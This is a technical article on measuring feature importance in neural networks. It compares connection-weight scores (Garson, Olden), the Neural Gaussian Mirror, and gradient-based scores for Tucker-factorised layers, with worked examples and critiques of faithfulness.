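# Interpreting feature importance in neural networks from factorised weights and gradients

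## What feature importance means and how a layer is factorised

A neural network is a function with many adjustable constants, called weights. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps to reduce the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers on a set of examples. Even if the trained network is very accurate, its users may not know how it gets its answers, because no single weight means much by itself. Feature importance is a common remedy. An input feature is one coordinate of the network's input data, such as a pixel or a column of a table, and its feature importance is a number meant to express how much it matters.

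Many methods assign importance scores by changing a network's inputs and measuring how its outputs change. Others write a layer's weight matrix as a product of smaller factors and use the size of those factors, or of their gradients during training, as the measure of importance. This is appealing because training already computes most of these numbers. But it is unclear whether they measure importance, partly because people use the word for several different quantities.

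### One layer and its two gradients

The basic building block is the fully connected layer,

$$y = Wx + b,$$

where $x$ is the vector of inputs, $y$ the vector of outputs, $W$ the weight matrix and $b$ a vector of constant offsets. Take a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, the format of the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, and feed it into a layer of 300 units, as Calvi, Moniri and colleagues (2019), in *Compression and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks via Tucker Tensor Layer*, did. Laid out as one long vector, the image has 784 numbers. So $W$ has 300 rows and 784 columns, which makes 235,200 weights, and each pixel owns one column. In a full network a simple nonlinear function acts on $y$ and further layers follow.

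Two different derivatives go by the name "gradient" here, and confusing them causes a lot of trouble. Write $L$ for the loss on one image and $\delta = \partial L/\partial y$ for its derivative with respect to the 300 outputs of the layer. The weight gradient is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = \delta x^\top,$$

so its entry for unit $k$ and pixel $j$ is just $\delta_k x_j$. Training subtracts a small multiple of it from $W$ at each step. The input gradient is the derivative of the network's output $f$ with respect to the pixels,

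$$\nabla_x f = W^\top \frac{\partial f}{\partial y},$$

and it gives the sensitivity of the output to a small change in each pixel. The pixel's own value multiplies the weight gradient. The pixel's weights multiply the input gradient.

If a corner pixel is black, with value 0, in every training image, its weight gradient $\delta_k x_j$ is zero at every step. Training then never changes the pixel's 300 weights, unless the procedure also shrinks all weights slightly, as many do. Those weights keep their random starting values, so the input gradient at that pixel is generally not zero, and changing the pixel to white generally changes the output. Weight gradients also vanish when a network fits its training examples exactly under a squared-error loss, because $\delta$ is then zero, but the input gradients are unaffected. Anyone who uses weight gradients to measure importance must therefore record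 them during training.

### Three senses of importance

*Functional importance* is how much the trained network's output depends on a feature. In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) make ideas of this kind precise by defining what it means for a feature to have no importance. Feature $j$ is functionally null if some function $g$ of the other features satisfies $f(x) = g(x_{-j})$ for every possible input, where $x_{-j}$ is the input with feature $j$ left out. This definition depends only on $f$, not on any data. A weaker, pointwise version requires only that $\partial f/\partial x_j = 0$ at one particular input, so a pixel with zero gradient on one image may still matter on another.

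*Statistical importance* is how much information a feature carries about the target in the data, regardless of how any network uses it. Its marginal form measures the information the feature carries alone, and its conditional form measures what the feature adds once the other features are known. A feature can have either form of importance without the other. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard example of two fair coin tosses, where the target is 1 when the coins differ. Either coin alone carries no information about the target, but the two together determine it. Conversely, a noisy copy of an informative feature is useful alone but adds nothing once the original is known.

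*Training importance* is how much a feature drives the changes in the weights, for instance the total size of its weight gradients over a training run. Raskutti and colleagues define functional, statistical, predictive and causal notions of relevance, none of which concerns training. Training importance depends on the course of training, so it can differ between two runs that end in the same network.

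A network with two weights is enough to show that the three differ. Let $z$ be a random number with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the target equal $z$. The inputs are $x_1 = z$ and $x_2 = 3z$, the same measurement in two units. The network is $f = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, trained by gradient descent on half the mean squared error. The weights start at $w_1 = 0.9$ and $w_2 = -0.3$, so the output is $0.9z - 0.9z = 0$ on every example. Because $x_2$ is three times as large as $x_1$, the gradient for $w_2$ is three times the gradient for $w_1$ at every step, and $w_2$ moves three times as far. The weights converge when $w_1 + 3w_2 = 1$, at $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 0$.

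Which feature matters more depends on the definition of importance. Feature $x_1$ matters more functionally, because the trained network computes $f = x_1$ and ignores $x_2$. The two features are equally important statistically, because either one determines the target perfectly. Feature $x_2$ matters more in training, because its weight moved by 0.3 and the weight on $x_1$ moved by only 0.1.

The starting weights were chosen so that $w_2$ ends at exactly zero. If both weights start at zero, the same procedure ends at $w_1 = 0.1$ and $w_2 = 0.3$. The two networks give the same output on every example the data can contain, but their outputs differ when one feature is changed without the other. Raskutti and colleagues use a similar example with two identical features and $f = \tfrac12 x_1 + \tfrac12 x_2$. Each feature adds no information once the other is known, yet the network depends on both.

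The gap between functional and statistical importance also appears in ordinary data. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality for 25,535 people in an American health survey from age, income ratio, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. They explained the model with Shapley values, which split a prediction among the features by averaging what each one adds as features become known in different orders. Body mass index got zero credit when the calculation broke the correlations between features, but it got some credit when the calculation kept them, even though the model had never received it.

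Chen and colleagues do not call either version wrong. In a second test, on a model of loan defaults, they reset each applicant's top-ranked features to the average, and the predicted risk fell much faster when the ranking came from the version that breaks correlations. In a third, they simulated a drug response from 40 of 1,000 genes, and the version that keeps correlations recovered more of the 40. Breaking correlations therefore suits a rejected applicant who wants to know about the bank's model, while keeping them suits a biologist who wants to know about the genes. Scores that come from weights describe the model, and it takes a further argument to draw conclusions about the world from them. For example, a network can give a large weight to a suppressor variable, a feature that tells nothing about the target alone and only helps to cancel noise in another feature.

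Training importance is somewhat connected to functional importance, because whatever speeds up learning from a feature can affect how much the trained network uses it. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) built artificial datasets with two underlying features and controlled separately how well each one predicted the label and how large it was in the input. One feature predicted the label correctly 90% of the time and the other 85%. When the less predictive feature had 64 times the amplitude of the other, networks with nonlinear hidden layers relied on it more than a statistically optimal classifier would, and deeper networks did so more. Linear models showed little of this bias. ResNet-18, a standard image network, showed it when the less predictive of two objects in a picture was the larger one. Hermann and colleagues measured the trained networks'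 decisions, so their results show that a feature's scale affects its use, but not that the size of a gradient measures that use.

### Writing the weights as a product

The simplest matrix factorisation replaces $W$ with $AB$, where $A$ is 300 by $r$ and $B$ is $r$ by 784. The layer first reduces the image to $r$ numbers, then maps those to 300 outputs. Every matrix of this size has an exact factorisation with $r = 300$. A smaller $r$ limits what the layer can compute, but $A$ and $B$ together have fewer numbers to store than $W$ as long as $r$ is at most 216.

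The singular value decomposition is a factorisation with extra structure:

$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{300} \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top.$$

The $v_i$ are unit vectors in the 784-dimensional space of images, and the $u_i$ are unit vectors in the 300-dimensional space of outputs. The vectors in each set are orthogonal to one another. $W$ maps $v_i$ to $\sigma_i u_i$, so the singular value $\sigma_i \ge 0$ is the gain for an input along $v_i$. Each triple $(u_i, \sigma_i, v_i)$ is a singular mode. Keeping only the $r$ modes with the largest singular values gives the closest matrix to $W$, in squared error, among all products of inner size $r$. Because a singular mode is a pattern over all 784 pixels, a large $\sigma_i$ does not by itself single out any input feature.

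Both of these treat the image as a list, which loses the information about which pixels are neighbours. Rearranging $W$ as a tensor keeps that information. The textbook chapter *Tensors and their subparts* defines a tensor as an array with more than two axes. Here the array is 28 by 28 by 300, and the entry $w_{ijk}$ is the weight from the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$ to unit $k$. The axes, called tensor modes (unrelated to singular modes), are image rows, image columns and units. The rearrangement doesn't change the weights or the output.

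Tensors have two main decompositions, which Richemond, Kolbeinsson and Guo (2019), in *Biologically inspired architectures for sample-efficient deep reinforcement learning*, describe as counterparts of the singular value decomposition for more than two axes. The CP decomposition (for "canonical polyadic") is a sum of $R$ rank-one tensors,

$$w_{ijk} = \sum_{r=1}^{R} \lambda_r\, a_{ir}\, b_{jr}\, c_{kr}.$$

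Each term is the product of a weight $\lambda_r$ and three profiles, one down the image, one across it and one over the units. The profiles are the columns of three factor matrices, of sizes 28 by $R$, 28 by $R$ and 300 by $R$.

The Tucker decomposition also has one factor matrix per tensor mode, but it lets every profile combine with every other through a small core tensor $G$:

$$w_{ijk} = \sum_{p=1}^{P}\sum_{q=1}^{Q}\sum_{s=1}^{S} g_{pqs}\, U^{(1)}_{ip}\, U^{(2)}_{jq}\, U^{(3)}_{ks}.$$

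The core is $P$ by $Q$ by $S$, and the factors are 28 by $P$, 28 by $Q$ and 300 by $S$. If the core is zero except along its diagonal, the formula becomes CP, a special case that Hamreras, Singh and Orus (2025) also point out in *Tensorization is a powerful but underexplored tool for compression and interpretability*. With a core of 10 by 10 by 30, $U^{(1)\top} X U^{(2)}$ first shrinks an image $X$ to 10 by 10, then the core turns those 100 numbers into 30, and $U^{(3)}$ expands the 30 into 300 outputs. Row $i$ of $U^{(1)}$ applies to all 28 pixels in row $i$ of the image, so someone reading this factor alone can at best rank image rows, not single pixels.

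The parameter counts below leave out the 300 offsets in $b$.

| Form of the weights | Numbers to store | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Full matrix | $300 \times 784$ | 235,200 |
| Product $AB$, $r = 30$ | $r(300 + 784)$ | 32,520 |
| Singular value decomposition, 30 modes kept | $r(300 + 784 + 1)$ | 32,550 |
| CP, $R = 30$ | $R(28 + 28 + 300 + 1)$ | 10,710 |
| Tucker, core 10 × 10 × 30 | $PQS + 28P + 28Q + 300S$ | 12,560 |
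| Tucker, core 5 × 5 × 10 | the same | 3,530 |

The two Tucker cores are the ones Calvi and colleagues tried in their Tucker tensor layer, a layer that learns the factors directly, and they report compression by factors of 18.73 and 66.63. Those figures are 235,200 divided by 12,560 and by 3,530. (Their written definition also counts full-size factor matrices in the uncompressed layer, which would raise the first figure to about 26.)

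### Checking whether a score is faithful

A score is faithful if it reflects what the network computes. Researchers cannot look up the true importance of a pixel, so they rely on indirect checks, which do not all test the same thing.

The most direct check is to remove or perturb a feature and see what happens. Permutation importance, for example, shuffles one feature's values across the examples and takes the rise in average loss as the score. Ewald and colleagues apply it to the model $f = x_1 - x_2$, where $x_2$ is an exact copy of $x_1$ and the target is unrelated to both. The expected squared error is 1 before shuffling $x_1$ and 3 after, so the feature scores 2. This score correctly shows that the model depends on $x_1$, but it is badly misleading if read as evidence that $x_1$ is related to the target. *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability* (2020) includes a related test,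 which requires a method to give a score of zero only to features the model does not depend on.

One can also retrain the network without the feature and compare the losses, a procedure called leave-one-covariate-out. Removing a duplicated feature does not raise the loss, because the new network uses the copy. The result is therefore evidence about conditional statistical importance and gives little information about the original network. Ewald and colleagues applied both procedures to a random forest that predicted daily bicycle rentals and got different orderings of the most important features. *xplainfi* (2026), a paper on software for such scores, points out that each score measures reliance under one particular intervention, not statistical dependence in general.

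Researchers can plant ground truth by arranging the data so that they know in advance which features matter. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) describes medical images with a timestamp on them, and labels so noisy that no model could predict them accurately from the medical content alone. An accurate model must therefore be using the timestamp, and a good method should credit the timestamp pixels. In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang (2019) trained models whose features had a known order of importance, and found that some widely used methods were more likely than others to credit the wrong features.

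Scores computed from factors should also be checked for invariance under reparametrisation, which is a change to the weights or factors that leaves the network's function the same. Hamreras and colleagues note that inserting a matrix and its inverse between neighbouring factors doesn't change the layer's weights. For example, if we multiply $A$ by ten and divide $B$ by ten in the product $AB$, the layer's outputs stay the same, but the entries of $B$ become ten times smaller and the weight gradient for $B$ becomes ten times larger. A score that differs after such a change depends on something besides the function. This check can only rule scores out, since a score of 1 for every pixel would pass it.

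## Products of connection weights from input to output

The oldest importance scores of this kind come from small networks. Ecologists and hydrologists wanted to know which of their measurements drove a network's predictions, and their networks often had a few inputs, one hidden layer (a layer between the inputs and the output) and a single output. In such a network, an input affects the output only through the hidden units, so the obvious way to score it is to multiply the two weights along each route to the output and add the products. The methods below differ mainly in how they add these products.

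### Absolute shares and signed sums

Write $w_{hi}$ for the weight from input $i$ to hidden unit $h$, and $v_h$ for the weight from that unit to the output. In 1991 G. D. Garson proposed a score built from absolute values. It takes each input's share of the weight entering a hidden unit, multiplies that share by the size of the unit's output weight, and adds over the hidden units. Dividing by the total makes the scores sum to 1:

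$$G_i = \frac{\sum_h \dfrac{|w_{hi}|}{\sum_m |w_{hm}|}\,|v_h|}{\sum_h |v_h|}.$$

*Prediction of phenolic compounds and glucose content from dilute inorganic acid pretreatment*, a study of biomass processing, uses this form. *Construction of a Robust Cofactor Self-Sufficient Bienzyme Biocatalytic System for Dye Decolorization* gives a different formula under the same name. It multiplies by the output weight before taking the shares, so the output weight appears in both the numerator and denominator and cancels. A hidden unit with almost no effect on the output then counts as much as any other. In *NeuralSens*, Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz (2022) describe a third version that sums the absolute products without taking shares within each hidden unit.

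All three versions throw away the signs. Kingston, Maier and Lambert, in *Understanding the Mechanisms Modelled by Artificial Neural Networks for Hydrological Prediction*, explain why this is a problem. An input may raise the output through one hidden unit and lower it through another. The two effects should partly cancel, but Garson's formula adds them together. In 2002 Olden and Jackson used a sum that keeps the signs:

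$$C_i = \sum_h v_h\, w_{hi}.$$

If the hidden units are linear, meaning they pass on their weighted sums unchanged, $C_i$ is the coefficient of $x_i$ in the network's output.

### An example with two inputs

Suppose input 1 has weights 2 and 2 to two hidden units, input 2 has weights 1 and 0, and the output weights are 1 and −1. With linear units and no offsets the output is

$$f = (2x_1 + x_2) - 2x_1 = x_2,$$

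so the network does not depend on input 1 at all. Garson's formula nevertheless gives input 1 two thirds of the first hidden unit and all of the second, which averages to 83%. The signed sum is $2 - 2 = 0$ for input 1 and 1 for input 2, and both numbers are right.

Now make the hidden units ReLUs, which pass on positive sums and turn negative ones into zero. The weights stay the same, but the output becomes

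$$f = \max(0,\, 2x_1 + x_2) - \max(0,\, 2x_1).$$

When $x_2$ is held at 1, the output is 0 at $x_1 = -0.5$, 0.5 at $x_1 = -0.25$, and 1 when $x_1$ is zero or positive. The network therefore depends on input 1, so the signed score of 0 is wrong.

The root-mean-square input gradient, a kind of typical slope, measures how much the network's output depends on each input when the inputs are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

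| | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Garson's score | 83% | 17% |
| Signed product | 0 | 1 |
| Typical slope, linear units | 0 | 1 |
| Typical slope, ReLU units | 0.77 | 0.71 |

By this measure, input 1 matters slightly more than input 2 in the ReLU network, but input 1 doesn't matter at all in the linear one. Because the two networks have identical weights, any score based only on the weights must be the same for both, however it combines the products, and so must be wrong for at least one of them.

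The choice of Garson formula matters too. If the second output weight shrinks from −1 to −0.01, the linear network computes $1.98x_1 + x_2$. The version that keeps the output weights gives input 1 a score of 67%, close to its 66% share of the two slopes. The version in which they cancel still gives 83%. (The first of these also changes under a rescaling of a ReLU unit that leaves the network's function alone, while the signed product does not.)

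### Sums over paths in deeper networks

The signed score extends easily to more layers. A path goes from an input to the output through one unit in each hidden layer, and its value is the product of the weights along it. The score of an input is the sum over all its paths. Nobody has to list the paths, because multiplying the weight matrices together gives the same number. For a network with weight matrices $W_1, \dots, W_k$ and output weights $v$, the scores of all the inputs are the entries of

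$$v^\top W_k \cdots W_2 W_1.$$

Garson designed his formula for networks with one hidden layer, but others have extended it. *Survival prediction models since liver transplantation*, for instance, extends it to two hidden layers.

The input gradient has almost the same form, as Xing, Gui and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Gaussian Mirror for Controlled Feature Selection in Neural Networks*, point out:

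$$\nabla_x f^\top = v^\top D_k W_k \cdots D_2 W_2 D_1 W_1.$$

Each $D_t$ is a diagonal matrix holding the slopes of the activation functions in layer $t$ at the current input. For ReLUs each slope is 0 or 1, so the gradient sums only the paths on which every unit is active, whereas the path score sums all paths, whether or not their units are active. In the example above, input 1 has one path worth 2 and another worth −2. When $x_1$ is slightly negative and $x_2$ is 1, only the first path is active, and the gradient with respect to $x_1$ is 2.

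The signed product does have a clear functional meaning for a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs, no offsets, and inputs distributed symmetrically around zero. Each hidden unit is active half the time, so the average input gradient is exactly half the signed product. This average can be zero even when the gradients at individual inputs are large. For example, two ReLUs with incoming weights 1 and −1 and output weights of 1 compute $|x_1|$ exactly, but the signed product is 0.

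Offsets cause a separate problem, because none of these scores includes them. The NeuralNetTools software package computes both kinds of score, and its manual page *Variable importance using connection weights* includes a sample network that illustrates this. The network has two inputs and two hidden units. The first hidden unit has an offset of 13.12 and incoming weights of 1.49 and 0.16. The second has an offset of −0.11 and incoming weights of −0.19 and −0.16. The output weights are −0.52 and 0.81. The signed products sum to −0.93 for input 1 and −0.21 for input 2, so input 1 appears to matter more than four times as much as input 2.

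But if the hidden units are logistic, a common choice that limits each unit's output to between 0 and 1, the first unit's offset of 13.12 keeps its output within about 0.00001 of 1 for all inputs between −1 and 1. That unit is effectively constant, so only the second responds to the inputs, and its weights of −0.19 and −0.16 are nearly equal. The sample only shows users how to call the function, and no one trained it to predict anything. However, a trained network can also contain saturated units, and a product of weights does not show which units are saturated.

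Pizarroso and colleagues recommend partial derivatives over either score for this sort of reason, since derivatives depend on the activation functions and input values as well as the weights. They summarise the derivatives over a dataset by their mean, standard deviation and root mean square. The mean alone would not help in the ReLU example, where it is 0 for input 1. Their claim that the derivatives will be the same for any network that predicts accurately enough is too strong. The two networks in the previous section that learned from one measurement recorded in two units gave identical outputs on all possible data but had different derivatives.

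### Tests on data with known importance

A 2003 review compared eight methods that ecologists used, but it used field data, where nobody knew the true importance of the variables. Olden, Joy and Death (2004), in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, instead used simulated data whose relationships they had set. They repeated the simulation many times and compared each method's ranking of the variables with the true ranking.

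The signed product was the most accurate method. Its average similarity to the true ranking was 0.92, while the other methods scored between 0.28 and 0.74. It was the only method that consistently ranked all the variables correctly. The others identified only the first few important variables or none. Garson's algorithm performed worst, though it was the most popular method in the ecological literature.

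Fischer (2015), in *How to determine the unique contributions of input-variables*, disputed this. He argued that most of the systematic comparisons had the same methodological shortcomings, and ran a new simulation designed to avoid them. Garson's method did better than the signed product in every sample he simulated.

The two simulation studies have opposite results, but both could be right about their own data, so neither supports a general ranking of the methods. If each input pushes the output in only one direction, and the network contains some redundant routes that cancel, the signed sum will do well and Garson's method will not. The signed sum can entirely miss an input with a U-shaped effect, like $|x_1|$, while Garson's score will at least be positive.

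The known importance in such a simulation is a property of the data, which the previous section called statistical importance. A score can disagree with it because the score is bad or because the network learned something else.

Kingston and colleagues ran into this ambiguity. They simulated a time series in which each value depends on the values 1, 4 and 9 steps earlier, with coefficients 0.3, −0.6 and −0.5, plus random noise. They gave a network the previous 15 values and used a version of Olden and Jackson's randomisation test to discard inputs. The test shuffles the targets, retrains the network, records the signed products, and repeats this many times. It keeps an input if its product in the original network exceeds 95% of those from the networks trained on shuffled targets.

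After several rounds of discarding and retraining, the procedure found the three correct inputs and removed all the hidden units. The signed products of the final network were 0.31, −0.68 and −0.56 with one training algorithm and 0.27, −0.69 and −0.57 with another. This is a good result, though without hidden units the final network is just a linear regression.

An intermediate network had all 15 inputs and two hidden units. Its two largest products, 3.50 and 3.53, belonged to the values 12 and 13 steps back, which play no direct part in the series. The three real inputs had products of 0.87, −1.34 and −0.99. The network's prediction error was still 0.542, against 0.544 for the correct three-input network, and plots of the two networks' outputs nearly coincided.

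Kingston and colleagues concluded that the larger network had learned the wrong relationship, and that prediction error could not reveal it. However, the products may be misleading. If the output rose by 3.5 for every unit of those two inputs, the predictions would vary several times as much as the series does, and the error would be very large. A flat stretch of a hidden unit's activation function, as in the software example, would explain both the large products and the good predictions. Changing the value 12 steps back and observing the output would have shown whether the network had learned the wrong relationship.

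### Current use

Both scores remain in use outside machine learning. *A novel MOF-based electrochemical sensor for simultaneous quantification of nitrophenols* uses Garson's method on a network that estimates the concentrations of two similar compounds from two electrical currents, and finds that each compound's own current matters most. Ignoring the signs probably does little harm here. In the first three hidden units of one compound's weight table, every product for its own current is positive and every product for the other current is negative, so nothing cancels within either input. A signed sum would also have shown the direction of each effect.

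*Modeling the relationship between residents' happiness and human settlement quality* also applies a "GARSON" method, but its printed formula contains weights from only one layer, so it matches none of the three versions of the Garson score above. *Exploring machine learning strategies for predicting cardiovascular disease risk factors* computes the signed product through several layers of a network trained on gene activity and blood pressure. Genes that earlier research had already linked to blood pressure received relatively high scores. This is encouraging for gene discovery, but it is evidence about statistical importance, and the same genes could score well in a network that barely used them.

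### Selecting features with the Neural Gaussian Mirror

Xing and colleagues use path scores to select features while controlling the false discovery rate, the expected fraction of selected features that are irrelevant. This use does not require the scores to be accurate explanations. A feature is irrelevant here if it has no conditional statistical importance, so a suppressor variable counts as relevant.

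The method replaces a feature $X_j$ with two noisy copies,

$$X_j^+ = X_j + c_j Z_j, \qquad X_j^- = X_j - c_j Z_j,$$

where $Z_j$ is random noise from a normal distribution. The constant $c_j$ sets the amount of noise, and the procedure chooses it to make the two copies as nearly independent as possible given the other features. A network then trains on the copies. If $X_j$ is useful, the network can recover it by giving both copies similar weight, because the noise cancels when it adds them. If $X_j$ is irrelevant, the network has no reason to treat the copies alike.

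Let $L^+$ and $L^-$ be the path scores of the two copies. The mirror statistic is

$$M_j = |L^+ + L^-| - |L^+ - L^-|.$$

This equals twice the smaller of the two magnitudes, positive if the scores have the same sign and negative if they have opposite signs. Useful features should get large positive values. Irrelevant ones should fall on either side of zero equally often, so the number of features on the negative side can be used to estimate how many irrelevant ones are on the positive side. Suppose 50 features score at least $t$ and 5 score $-t$ or less. Then about 5 of the 50 are probably irrelevant, an estimated false discovery proportion of 10%. The procedure picks the smallest threshold $t$ that keeps this estimate within the level the user wants.

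One version of the method trains a separate network for each feature, and a faster version mirrors all the features at once. Xing and colleagues tested both on simulated data with 1,000 examples, 30 relevant features and a target false discovery rate of 10%. They compared the power of each version, which is the fraction of relevant features it finds, with that of DeepPINK, an earlier method that compares each feature with a synthetic copy unrelated to the target.

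In one setting, with 500 features and a response that depended on the cube of a weighted sum, the faster version with a preliminary screening step had a false discovery rate of 9.2% and a power of 87%, compared with 15.5% and 41% for DeepPINK. With 2,000 features and the fifth power instead of the cube, the same version had a false discovery rate of 9.3% and a power of 74%, compared with 47.7% and 5% for DeepPINK.

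The false discovery rate was not always well controlled. Without screening, the faster version reached a rate of 33% on a linear model with 2,000 strongly correlated features. In a test on real tomato genotypes with simulated responses, the rate for the version that mirrors one feature at a time rose from 17.1% with 100 genetic markers to 29.6% with 2,000, against a target of 20%. The symmetry around zero is a theorem for linear models with normally distributed noise, but for neural networks the only evidence is these simulations.

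A score has to meet weaker requirements for selection than for explanation. The path scores of irrelevant features have to be symmetric in the right way, and those of relevant features have to be large often enough to stand out, but the scores do not have to be proportional to anything. If a flat activation function inflates the scores of both copies of a feature tenfold, the feature's importance looks ten times too large, but an irrelevant feature's importance is still as likely to be negative as positive. Cancellation may give a feature with a U-shaped effect two path scores near zero, so that it goes unselected, which lowers the power without adding a false discovery. Used as an explanation, the same scores would wrongly indicate that the network does not use the feature.

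The published tests make it hard to judge how often signed path scores cancel, because in all of them the response rises steadily with a weighted sum of the features. Each relevant feature therefore moves the response in only one direction, which makes cancellation unlikely.

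## Gradients of the factors in a Tucker tensor layer

Path scores use only a network's weights at the end of training. In *Tucker Tensor Layer in Fully Connected Neural Networks*, Calvi, Moniri and colleagues (2019) wrote a layer as a Tucker decomposition and proposed using the size of its factors' weight gradients, recorded while the layer trains, to judge which features of the data matter most in training. They later revised the paper, retitled it *Compression and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks via Tucker Tensor Layer*, and added experiments on colour images.

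The proposal measures training importance, or how strongly training pushes on each factor. But Calvi and colleagues also say that it gives insight into how a network classifies, which is a claim about functional importance. Their experiments mostly compare the gradients with the visible structure of the images, which is closer to statistical importance.

### The layer as a product of matrices

Take the layer from the first section, which maps a 28 by 28 greyscale image $X$ to 300 units. Its weights form a 28 by 28 by 300 tensor. Unfolding a tensor means laying it out as a matrix, with one tensor mode down the side and all the others combined along the top. If we unfold this one along the units, we get back the ordinary 300 by 784 weight matrix, and the Tucker decomposition becomes

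$$W = U^{(3)}\, G_{(3)} \left(U^{(2)} \otimes U^{(1)}\right)^\top.$$

Here $G_{(3)}$ is the core, unfolded in the same way. The Kronecker product $\otimes$ contains every product of an entry of one matrix with an entry of the other. Writing $\mathrm{vec}(X)$ for the image laid out as one long vector, the output of the layer is

$$y = U^{(3)}\, G_{(3)} \left(U^{(2)} \otimes U^{(1)}\right)^\top \mathrm{vec}(X) + b.$$

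A colour image has a third mode for its colour channels, so the bracket contains one more factor. A standard identity moves the factors from the weights onto the image:

$$y = U^{(3)}\, G_{(3)}\, \mathrm{vec}\!\left(U^{(1)\top} X\, U^{(2)}\right) + b.$$

In this form $U^{(1)}$ combines only the rows of the image and $U^{(2)}$ combines only its columns. Calvi and colleagues argue that because each factor belongs to one tensor mode of the data, its gradient should carry information about that mode, and that modes that are "richer in structure" should have more significant gradients.

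Each factor matrix in a Tucker layer corresponds to one mode. A larger gradient for a factor doesn't necessarily mean that its mode is more important, as the formula for the gradient shows.

### The gradient of one factor

Calvi and colleagues derive the gradient using the chain rule in three steps: from the loss to the layer's output, from the output to the weight matrix, and from the weight matrix to the factor. The natural unfolding for $U^{(1)}$ has rows indexed by image row, while the layer uses the unfolding with rows indexed by unit, so they add a permutation matrix in the last step to put the entries in the right order.

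The result has a simple form. Let $D$ be the weight gradient of the whole layer, arranged as a tensor with entries $\delta_k x_{ij}$. Then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial U^{(n)}} = D_{(n)} B_n,$$

where $D_{(n)}$ is $D$ unfolded along mode $n$, and $B_n$ is the product of the core and all the *other* factors. For a greyscale image this becomes

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial U^{(1)}} = X\, U^{(2)} M^\top, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial U^{(2)}} = X^\top U^{(1)} M,$$

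where $M$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the shrunken image $U^{(1)\top} X U^{(2)}$. For a set of images, we add up these gradients.

The gradient for the row factor contains the column factor, and vice versa. For example, suppose a 2 by 2 image $X$ has ones in its top row and zeros in its bottom row. The layer has a single output with weights $w_{ij} = u_i v_j$, where $u$ is the row factor, $v$ is the column factor and the core is 1. If the derivative of the loss with respect to the output is also 1, the gradient for $u$ is $Xv$ and the gradient for $v$ is $X^\top u$.

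| Row factor $u$ | Column factor $v$ | Gradient for $u$ | Its size | Gradient for $v$ | Its size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, 0) | 2 | (1, 1) | 1.41 |
| (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (0, 0) | 0 | (1, 1) | 1.41 |

Both cases use the same image, which varies only between its two rows, but the row factor has the larger gradient in one case and a zero gradient in the other.

If the signs in $v$ are random, the squared size of the gradient for $u$ is 4 half the time and 0 half the time, so it averages 2, the same as the squared size of the gradient for $v$. The two gradients have the same average squared size for *any* set of images if the entries of $U^{(1)}$ and $U^{(2)}$ start as independent random numbers with mean zero and the same variance, and the output errors do not yet depend on them. A consistent difference between the modes therefore has to develop during training.

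Making any one factor 1% larger makes all the weights 1% larger. So if we multiply each entry of a factor by its gradient and add up the results, the total is the same for every factor at every step of training, and we cannot use it to distinguish the modes. When the factors have equal overall size, their gradients can differ only in how they would change each factor's pattern.

### From a gradient to a score

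The score for mode $n$ is

$$S_n = \frac{1}{I_n R_n}\left\lVert \frac{\partial L}{\partial U^{(n)}} \right\rVert_F.$$

The Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. $I_n$ is the length of the mode and $R_n$ is the number of columns in its factor, so the gradient has $I_n R_n$ entries.

This gives one number per axis. A greyscale image with 784 pixels gets two scores, one for its rows as a whole and one for its columns as a whole. The scores can only show whether one axis matters more than another, for example that vertical position matters more than horizontal position, or that colour matters more than either. They cannot rank input features, although Calvi and colleagues write of finding out which data features have more influence on training.

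One could get more detail from the gradient matrix by taking the norm of each row separately and ranking the image rows by these norms. However, an image row that is black in every example would raise the same problem as the black corner pixel in the first section.

Adding up the gradients before taking the norm also loses information, because opposing gradients cancel. If half the images push a factor one way and the other half push it the opposite way, the sum may be close to zero even though every image has a large gradient. The two groups may well be the classes the network is learning to tell apart.

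The training method affects the score too. *Geometry-Aware Training of Factorized Layers in Tensor Tucker Format* (Zangrando, 2024) describes a way to train Tucker factors so that the layer follows the training of the unfactorised layer as closely as possible at each step. The method also changes the rank of each mode, $R_n$, during training. Since $R_n$ is in the denominator of the score, the score could jump when the rank changes, even with the same data and nearly the same weights.

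### Black rows and black columns

Calvi and colleagues began with artificial images that varied along only one axis. Each image was 28 by 28 pixels and white, with black rows at random positions in one dataset and black columns at random positions in the other. They trained for 50 epochs (passes through the training data) and stored both scores at each epoch.

The row score was larger than the column score in every epoch with black rows, and the column score was larger with black columns. Using both datasets is a good design choice, because a score that always favoured one axis would have failed on one of them.

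However, Calvi and colleagues do not report what labels the network had to predict, how many images they used, or the network's architecture. The omission of the labels matters most, because there is reason to think the score would have come out the same way whatever they were.

In each black-row image, all the columns are identical. If the layer has one output and the simplest possible factors, with one row profile $u$, one column profile $v$ and a core that is a single number $g$, then every entry of $v$ gets the same gradient. Training therefore raises or lowers these entries together, and if they move far enough, they end up nearly equal.

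Now describe image $m$ by a vector $r_m$ that lists the brightness of its 28 rows. Multiply each $r_m$ by the output error for that image and call the sum $s$. When the entries of $v$ are equal, the gradients have sizes

$$\left\lVert\frac{\partial L}{\partial u}\right\rVert = \sqrt{28}\,|g|\,\lVert s\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert, \qquad \left\lVert\frac{\partial L}{\partial v}\right\rVert = \sqrt{28}\,|g|\,|s^\top u|.$$

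If $u$ and $v$ have the same length, the column gradient cannot be larger than the row gradient. The two are equal only if $u$ points along $s$ or both gradients are zero. The inequality holds for every $s$, so it would hold even if the labels, which affect $s$, were random.

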